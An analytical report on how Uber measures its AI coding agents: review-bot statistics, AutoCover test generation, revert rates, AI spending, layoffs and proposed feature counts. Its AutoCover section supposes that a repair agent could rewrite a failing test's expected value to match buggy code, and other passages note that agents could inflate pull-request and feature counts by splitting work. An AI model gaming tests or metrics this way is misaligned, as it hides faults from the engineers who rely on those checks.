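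According to Medisetty, Uber tests uReview for missed bugs using a benchmark built from real pull requests with known bugs. It scores uReview on precision, recall and their combined score, F1 (53% in the example). Switching models improved uReview's F1 and greatly reduced its cost. But the benchmark can contain only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it may be easier than real review.

In August 2025 uReview had access to the code but not to past pull requests, database designs or feature flag settings. Choudhary and colleagues therefore considered it much better at catching bugs visible in the code than at judging whether a design made sense. Uber has since let teams connect their own review agents to past pull requests and internal documentation.

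Bond and Ketkar gave newer figures in 2026. uReview was posting about 25,000 comments a week, and code authors addressed 67% of them, including almost three quarters of those it rated as severe. About 10% of comments received any feedback, and 4% of pull requests received some negative feedback. Because so few comments received feedback, the low rate of complaints is weak evidence that engineers were satisfied. Ketkar also said that quality and accuracy were about 70% higher than with a simple version of the tool, but didn't define either term.

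The addressed rate will become less informative as agents write more of the code. Bond observed that an agent will fix 100 trivial points that would annoy an engineer. If agents act on every comment, the rate will approach 100% whether or not the comments are right. A wrong comment can lead an agent to change correct code, then change it back after another review. Uber has relied on engineers' complaints to improve uReview, and it will get fewer as engineers read less of the code.

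Choudhary and colleagues estimate that uReview saves about 1,500 hours a week, assuming that a second human reviewer would need ten minutes per commit to look for the same problems. Uber presumably wouldn't have assigned a second reviewer to all 10,000 weekly commits, so most of these hours are extra checking rather than time that engineers got back. It may still be valuable, particularly for changes whose only human reviewer is in a hurry.

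### AutoCover and the limits of test coverage

Uber also uses AI to write tests. By September 2025, its AutoCover system was generating about 11% of all new tests that engineers reviewed and added to the codebase (Rastenis, Chou and colleagues, *Automated Software Test Generation at Industry Scale*, 2026). AutoCover lists situations a piece of code should handle, writes a test for each, runs the tests and tries to repair any that fail. It can do this in the background while an engineer types, or go through old code on its own and submit the tests for review.

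Rastenis and colleagues call a test viable if it passes and either runs lines that no earlier test ran or covers a new situation. AutoCover produces viable tests about 20% of the time for Java, 40% for Go and 80% for Python. Engineers accept about 44% of the viable tests it offers in the editor. On a sample of Uber's Go code, experts rated AutoCover's tests well above Cursor's.

These figures are about producing tests, and none of them measures bugs. Uber aims for tests to cover at least 85% of new code, but coverage measures only which lines the tests run. Suppose Uber wants to give a discount on fares of $50 or more, and an engineer writes code that applies it only above $50. Tests with fares of $40 and $60 can run every line and pass, giving 100% coverage, even though a rider with a $50 fare would be charged too much.

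A third test with a $50 fare would expose the mistake by failing. But AutoCover counts only passing tests as viable and sends failing ones for repair. That is probably right for most failing tests, because the test itself is wrong. In this case, however, the repair agent could wrongly change the expected fare to match the code. The test would then pass, and it would fail if someone later corrected the discount.

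To avoid useless tests, AutoCover rejects those that merely detect that the code has changed. It also uses mutation testing, which introduces small deliberate faults and checks whether any test fails. If AutoCover changes "more than" to "less than" in the discount code and every test still passes, the tests are too weak. This is a better measure than coverage and shows whether the tests would catch a future mistake, but it treats the existing code as correct, so it doesn't show whether the code already contains one.

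Rastenis and colleagues acknowledge that test coverage is an incomplete goal, since the same lines of code can run in several different situations. AutoCover's tests are likely to be most useful when someone later upgrades or reorganises old code and needs to know whether its behaviour has changed. Agents increasingly do this maintenance at Uber, so better tests for old code could make it safer.

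### Uber's missing revert rate

The most direct evidence on Uber's agents would be how often engineers undo their changes. Uber tracks the revert rate and time to repair for its managed agents (those that run automatically as part of Uber's own systems), but Medisetty gives no values for either. His August post concludes that Uber cut its unit costs while "improving/maintaining output quality", but readers can't check this for the agents that write code without those numbers.

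Uber's other accounts of its agents have the same gap. Orosz notes that Uber's engineers reported heavy AI users opening 52% more pull requests than others, but said nothing about the quality of the product. AI Engineer warns in its write-up of the talk by Medisetty and Huda that adoption and output figures alone don't establish software quality. The talk included no revert rate either.

A published rate could still mislead, because most of Minion's early tasks were toil. Suppose agents and engineers each merge 1,000 pull requests:

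| | Agents' pull requests | Reverted | Engineers' pull requests | Reverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 800 | 16 (2%) | 300 | 3 (1%) |
| New features | 200 | 12 (6%) | 700 | 35 (5%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 28 (2.8%) | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) |

The agents have a lower overall revert rate than the engineers only because a larger share of their work is easy. Their revert rate is higher than the engineers' on both the easy and the harder work.

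Comparing Uber's agent-attributed 70% with the remaining 30% would be just as difficult. Once engineers use agents for most of their work, the changes they still write alone are unusual. Some may be too difficult or too sensitive to give to an agent, and others may be one-word edits that aren't worth a prompt. The revert rate for these changes could be high or low for reasons unrelated to who wrote the code.

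A fairer comparison would match pull requests by type of work, size and the importance of the service they change, and would separate fully autonomous changes from those a person and an agent wrote together. For each group, Uber could count reverts, corrective fixes and incidents over the same period, such as the 90 days after the merge. It should report them per completed task as well as per pull request, because one reverted pull request gives a revert rate of 2% if an agent split the task into 50 pull requests, but 100% if an engineer did the whole task in one.

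Uber could go further with maintenance jobs, many of which either agents or engineers can do. It could randomly assign several hundred suitable jobs to Minion or to engineers and track the resulting code for a few months. Uber already gives each agent an identity, and about once a month it searches its incident reviews for lessons to turn into new maintenance tasks. If it also recorded who or what wrote the change behind each incident, it could measure faults that don't lead to reverts.

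## Costs, product results and Uber's search for a better measure

In 2026, Uber's bill for AI tools quickly exceeded what the company had planned. Faults and slow reviews are further drawbacks of AI-written code, but they seldom appear in a budget.

### A year's budget in four months

In April Naga said that Uber had already spent its entire 2026 AI budget. News reports differ on which budget he meant. *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026) describes a budget for AI coding tools. *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI’s ChatGPT Work agent* (Constantin, 2026) mentions only Claude Code, and Mills writes that Uber used up its IT budget in the first quarter. Mills's version is the least likely, because an IT budget normally covers much more than AI.

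The timing of the budget explains much of the overrun. Krishnamurthy told investors on Uber's May earnings call that the company had set its budgets in November and underestimated the tools, and that new models had arrived in December. According to Angelo, Uber had also encouraged heavy use with an internal leaderboard that ranked teams by their AI use. The overrun is good evidence that Uber forecast poorly, but it doesn't help much in judging whether the company spent the money well.

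Uber raised the budget and began to control spending. Willison's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026) quotes a June Bloomberg report of a $1,500 monthly limit per employee for each AI coding tool. By August, Medisetty was describing a looser system, with one allowance for all the interactive tools. Engineers get a Slack message when they reach 50%, 80% and 100% of their expected spending, and a manager can approve more.

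Medisetty says total AI spending has "relatively stabilized since April", while weekly agent requests grew 9.4 times between February and August. The request figure therefore includes growth from before April, when spending was still rising. His chart shows higher costs in August than in February.

Uber's bill could be stable and still be large. If Uber used up a year's budget in four months, spending at that rate for a full year would come to three times the budget. This is only a rough guide, because Medisetty gives no dollar amounts and his total may cover more tools than the budget did.

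### What executives said about returns

Khosrowshahi made the optimistic case to investors in May, saying that slower headcount growth would offset the rising cost of AI. As evidence that the tools were helping, he cited more commits per engineer and more lines of code, which are both measures of activity. He did not claim a productivity gain of any particular size, but said the trade would be "well worth it" if every employee could raise their throughput by 20%, 30%, 50% or 100%.

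Uber's engineers had heard a different message about hiring. In the talk that DX published, Smith said Khosrowshahi wanted to hire more engineers because AI made each one more valuable. Both positions make sense. If AI makes engineers 30% more productive, each new hire is worth more, but Uber needs fewer engineers to complete a fixed list of projects. How many it should employ depends on how many worthwhile projects it still has to do.

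Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, was more doubtful later that month in the Masters of Scale podcast interview *Uber’s swerve on gas prices, hotels & a driverless future*. He said he had asked senior engineering leaders how many rejected projects had gone ahead because of AI. "That link is not there yet," he said. He thought Uber might be shipping more, but found it very hard to connect the usage statistics with useful features for customers. He added that Uber will have to weigh token costs against headcount, and that this trade is harder to justify without such a connection.

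The same interview seems to be the origin of a claim that AI raised productivity at Uber by 25%. The Mainstream's *Uber says AI coding tools boosted productivity by 25%* attributes the figure to Macdonald's appearance on the podcast, but the transcript contains no such statement. He uses the number 25% in two ways:

- He gives "25% of code commits" as the kind of AI statistic that companies announce, then speaks of 25% of "our code commits" coming through Claude Code.
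- He says it is hard to show that Uber is now producing 25% more useful consumer features.

So the 25% was a share of commits, and possibly only an example. Neither use is a measured gain in productivity.

The mistake probably came from a shortened quotation. Angelo's article and The Mainstream both quote the sentence about 25% more features but leave out the one about commits. Without it, readers could easily assume that Uber had measured a 25% gain somewhere but had not seen it in features.

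### Layoffs and business results

Uber cut 3,300 jobs in September, 10% of its staff, as Compton (2026) reported in *Uber to cut thousands of jobs in sweeping restructuring effort*. In a memo to employees, Khosrowshahi said that the company had too many layers of management, too much coordination and too many overlapping teams, and that it wanted people in fewer locations. The memo doesn't mention AI. The number of managers fell by 20%, partly because some moved to jobs without direct reports, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Uber to Cut 3,300 Jobs Globally in Company Overhaul* (2026).

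In July, Uber laid off 10% of its customer-service team and linked the cuts to its use of AI, as Constantin notes. Because Uber was willing to cite AI then, its September explanation is somewhat more believable. But Khosrowshahi had also told investors that Uber would hire less to pay for AI, so AI may have influenced the decision without being the main reason.

Six laid-off employees told Business Insider that AI had taken on much more of the work in their last months at Uber. One said a task took a fifth as long with a tool, according to IT之家's Chinese summary, *优步全球范围裁员 10%，被裁员工称 AI 已大举渗透日常工作* (2026). The employees whose jobs the summary describes worked in advertising, customer support and AI evaluation, so their accounts provide little evidence about software engineering.

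Khosrowshahi wrote that Uber would reinvest the savings in growth and innovation. Fortune (2026) reported the cuts alongside the $10 billion that Uber expects to commit to self-driving cars.

The reorganisation will make AI's effect harder to measure. Its stated aim is to let people spend more time building and less time coordinating. If Uber's engineers merge more pull requests in 2027, the cause could be fewer meetings rather than AI. Ratios based on total headcount will also improve. With the same number of trips and 10% fewer employees, trips per employee rise by 11%.

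Uber's financial results don't settle the question either. Growth in gross bookings, roughly the total value of what customers order through Uber, barely changed while the use of agents multiplied. Bookings grew 21% in the first quarter of 2026. In the third quarter they grew 20%, to $59.8 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026).

The agents may still have achieved something. One percentage point of growth in the third quarter was worth about $500 million in bookings, so even a very valuable set of new features could be hard to spot in the growth rate. Other changes were happening too. Krishnamurthy said in May that lower insurance costs had let Uber reduce some US fares, and that more people were taking trips as a result. New features can also take longer than two quarters to attract customers.

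### The cost equation

Medisetty explains Uber's AI bill with an equation of six terms:

total spending = users × sessions per user × turns per session × requests per turn × tokens per request × price per token

A session is one stretch of work with an agent. A turn is one instruction and everything the agent does in response, which may require many requests to the AI model. In an invented example, an engineer runs 100 sessions a month, with 5 turns per session, 20 requests per turn and 100,000 tokens per request. At an average of $1 per million tokens, the monthly bill is $1,000, or $10 per session. A sample dashboard in Medisetty's post shows 433 sessions for $4,162, or about $9.61 per session.

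Because the terms multiply, halving any one of them halves the bill. Uber wants the first two to grow and tries to reduce the others:

- **Price per token.** Uber tests models on its own past work and sends simpler tasks to cheaper ones. When an agent hands part of a job to a helper agent, the helper uses a cheaper model by default.
- **Tokens per request.** Descriptions of more than 100 tools used to add 50,000–70,000 tokens to the start of a session, and the agent sent them again at every turn. Agents now look up a tool when they need it.
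- **Requests per turn.** Agents can query a map of Uber's code, data and teams instead of searching for everything themselves. In one test, an agent with the map found the right data in 38 seconds. Without it, the same model spent 20 minutes and gave a wrong answer.

Uber also saves money by keeping conversations in the model provider's cache for an hour instead of five minutes. If an engineer sends three messages ten minutes apart, Uber pays 1.25 times the normal price for the earlier conversation each time with the five-minute cache, or 3.75 times in total. With the one-hour cache, it pays double once and a tenth of the normal price twice, or 2.2 times in total. The five-minute cache is cheaper for short, continuous jobs, so Uber kept it for helper agents.

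In October, Uber decided to give more than 30,000 employees ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for office tasks, after a pilot with 1,000 users. The roughly 30-fold increase in users raises the total cost, but the default model limits the increase because it costs about a fifth as much as OpenAI's top model. If Uber pays by the token and employees use the agent as often as the pilot users did, the full rollout costs about six times as much as a pilot on the top model would have.

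Medisetty reports that, with the model held constant, the cost per 1,000 requests fell by almost 34% from its peak and the cost per session by 52%. These are real savings, but none of the six terms measures the value of the work. A task can even become more expensive when each request is cheaper. If an agent used to finish a task in 10 requests at 10 cents each, the task cost $1. If each request now costs 34% less but the agent needs 20 of them, the task costs $1.32. The cost per session can also fall because automated agents start many short sessions, even if longer jobs cost as much as before.

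For its managed agents, Uber also tracks the cost of each merged pull request, completed review or cleanup. These measures are better because an agent that fails cheaply no longer looks efficient. Medisetty describes them as costs "per unit of value delivered", but that is too generous, because the cost per pull request depends on how the agent divides the work. A $50 job costs $50 per merged pull request if the agent makes one, and $1 if it splits the same work into 50. Uber has not published these costs for the agents that write code.

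### How much extra value would cover the bill

A better measure would have to detect whether AI adds enough value to cover its cost. Suppose, for illustration, that an engineer costs a company $300,000 a year and produces work of equal value. If the company also spends $12,000 a year on AI for that engineer, the work must become 4% more valuable to cover the extra cost ($12,000 ÷ $300,000). For a team of 25, the AI bill would equal the cost of a 26th engineer, so the tools pay off if the team produces more with them than it would with another engineer.

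| AI spending per engineer per year | Extra value needed |
|---|---|
| $12,000 | 4% |
| $18,000 (one tool at the limit reported in June) | 6% |
| $36,000 (two tools at that limit) | 12% |
| $60,000 | 20% |

If every engineer's work became 20% more valuable, the lowest gain Khosrowshahi mentioned, spending anything under $60,000 would be worthwhile. Uber's estimate of a 19% gain for Copilot's heaviest users would also justify most of these amounts, but it is based on pull requests. If finished work grew only a third as fast as pull requests, the gain would be about 6%, which would easily cover $12,000 and roughly cover $18,000 but fall far short of $36,000.

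The calculation leaves out some costs. If an engineer's use of AI gives colleagues one extra hour of review a week, that is 2.5% of a 40-hour week, or $7,500 a year, which raises the break-even point from 4% to 6.5%. The break-even point can also be lower. If the engineer's work was already worth $600,000, a 2% improvement would pay for $12,000 of AI, although the company would still need 4% to keep the same value per dollar.

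### Three measures that failed

Uber's leaders had been asking for a figure like this for some time. Smith and Tibrewal describe three attempts to provide one or to find the engineers who benefited most.

Uber calculated "developer years saved" by multiplying the estimated time each AI tool saved on a task by the number of times people used the tool. Experts made the estimates, and Uber checked them against surveys. If a tool saves 10 minutes per use and people use it 12,000 times, it saves 2,000 hours, or about one developer year.

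Smith gives three reasons why Uber retired the measure. Engineers wondered whether a developer year saved meant one engineer fewer. Smith said that wasn't the intention, but Khosrowshahi's later promise of slower hiring suggests the worry was reasonable. The tools also changed so fast that Uber had to keep revising its estimates, which took a lot of work and made the results less credible. Most importantly, executives see a year of an engineer's time as a cost. They wanted to know what the company had gained, such as new revenue or a new feature, which the measure didn't show.

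With Copilot, Uber identified its most engaged engineers by the number of suggestions they saw. Background agents don't show suggestions, so Uber instead measured frequent use by counting engineers who used agents on 20 days a month. That group grew from 7% to 61% of engineers, and the measure became a target for some teams.

That is nearly every working day, but the measure doesn't account for how much engineers use agents on those days. An engineer who asks an agent one small question each morning qualifies, while a colleague who gives agents whole projects on 12 days a month doesn't.

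Uber is now working on a replacement measure that combines how many stages of the work an engineer delegates to agents, how much of each stage, and how regularly. It would distinguish between the two engineers in the example. But it still measures how people work rather than the value of what they produce, so an engineer who delegates the planning, coding, testing and review of a useless feature would get an excellent score.

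Pull requests per engineer remained a useful measure the longest, until a single task such as the 500-file rename could produce dozens of them. Smith regrets that companies can't collect a baseline once everyone has started using AI. Uber at least has years of old pull requests, which matter for the measure it wants to build next.

### Counting features

Uber's proposed system would sort pull requests by type, complexity and author, and combine this with feature velocity, the number of features shipped in a given period. Tibrewal's team has already begun sorting the pull requests.

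Along with the count, Uber would check whether work moves faster, using measures such as review wait times and build times, and whether quality holds up. It would also look for things its engineers could not have done before AI.

An invented example shows why the combination is useful. A team's records for the same quarter in two years look like this:

| | Before agents | With agents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
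| Merged pull requests | 300 | 600 | +100% |
| Maintenance | 100 | 370 | +270% |
| Feature work | 200 | 230 | +15% |
| Features shipped | 20 | 22 | +10% |

The number of pull requests has doubled, but most of the additional ones are classified as maintenance. If the features are equally valuable and the AI tools add 4% to the team's costs, a 10% increase in features means about 6% more features per dollar (1.10 ÷ 1.04). Any benefit from the maintenance would be additional.

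With data on the author and complexity of each pull request, Uber could also check whether agents do difficult work alone or only easy tasks. If agents wrote 40% of simple feature changes and 2% of complex ones, a rise in their overall share might mean only that Uber had found more simple work for them.

### What counts as a feature

Tibrewal calls feature velocity "agent-proof" because it counts features regardless of who wrote the code. That is true in principle, but the count depends on how Uber defines a feature, and he admits that his team doesn't have a clear definition yet.

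Tibrewal's team is grouping related pull requests and experiments into features, because Uber doesn't want to treat every experiment or project-tracker task as a feature. It may then sort the features into three layers: those that users see, those that support them, and infrastructure.

The number of features counted in the stadium pickup work depends on how its pieces are grouped. The work includes two versions of a screen, changes to the apps and new code on the server. It could count as one feature, as two competing versions, or as one visible feature and one supporting feature, depending on how closely related pieces must be to be grouped together. If Uber later switches it on in 20 cities with separate settings for each, a poorly designed method might count 20 more features.

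Agents could inflate this count too. Uber builds it partly from pull requests, and agents can split a job into many more of them than a person would. If the method tends to divide large groups of pull requests into several features, feature velocity will rise even when users get nothing extra. Uber could test for this by taking old features whose boundaries everyone agrees on, splitting their pull requests artificially and checking whether the count stays the same. It could then apply the method to records from before coding agents to get the baseline it lacks.

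Tibrewal says his team needs other teams and leadership to agree on what counts as a feature. Teams have an interest in a generous definition if leaders judge them by the resulting figure. Product managers could reduce this problem by defining each feature before work begins, and people outside the team could check a sample after launch.

Even an accurate count of features can mislead because features differ so much in value. A new type of ride may bring in more money than a hundred small improvements to a menu. If agents make small features quicker to build, teams will probably ship more of them, much as they did with pull requests. A target for the number of features would make this worse by encouraging teams to split one good feature into three. It would also discourage them from removing confusing features, because removing one may help users but adds nothing to the count.

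Small gains would be hard to detect in any case. If a team ships 25 features a quarter, the 4% gain needed to cover the AI bill in the example is one extra feature. If features ship independently of one another, chance alone typically moves a quarterly count of 25 by about five. The company would need to ship about 625 features a quarter for this variation to fall to 4%, and more to be confident that a 4% change between two quarters was real.

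Uber already judges new products by their results. Krishnamurthy told investors there was no single formula for returns, but a product should attract customers, make them use Uber more often or improve margins. Uber could judge a sample of features the same way, counting only those that people still use three months after launch. This would be harder to manipulate than a raw count, though infrastructure work would need a different test, such as fewer failures or lower running costs.

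Macdonald's question about rejected projects suggests another measure. At each planning round, Uber could record which projects it turns down for lack of engineers, then see how many it builds later and whether customers use them. Agents can't inflate this list because people write it before the work starts. Teams could still pad it with projects they never intended to build, so someone without a stake in the result would have to approve it.
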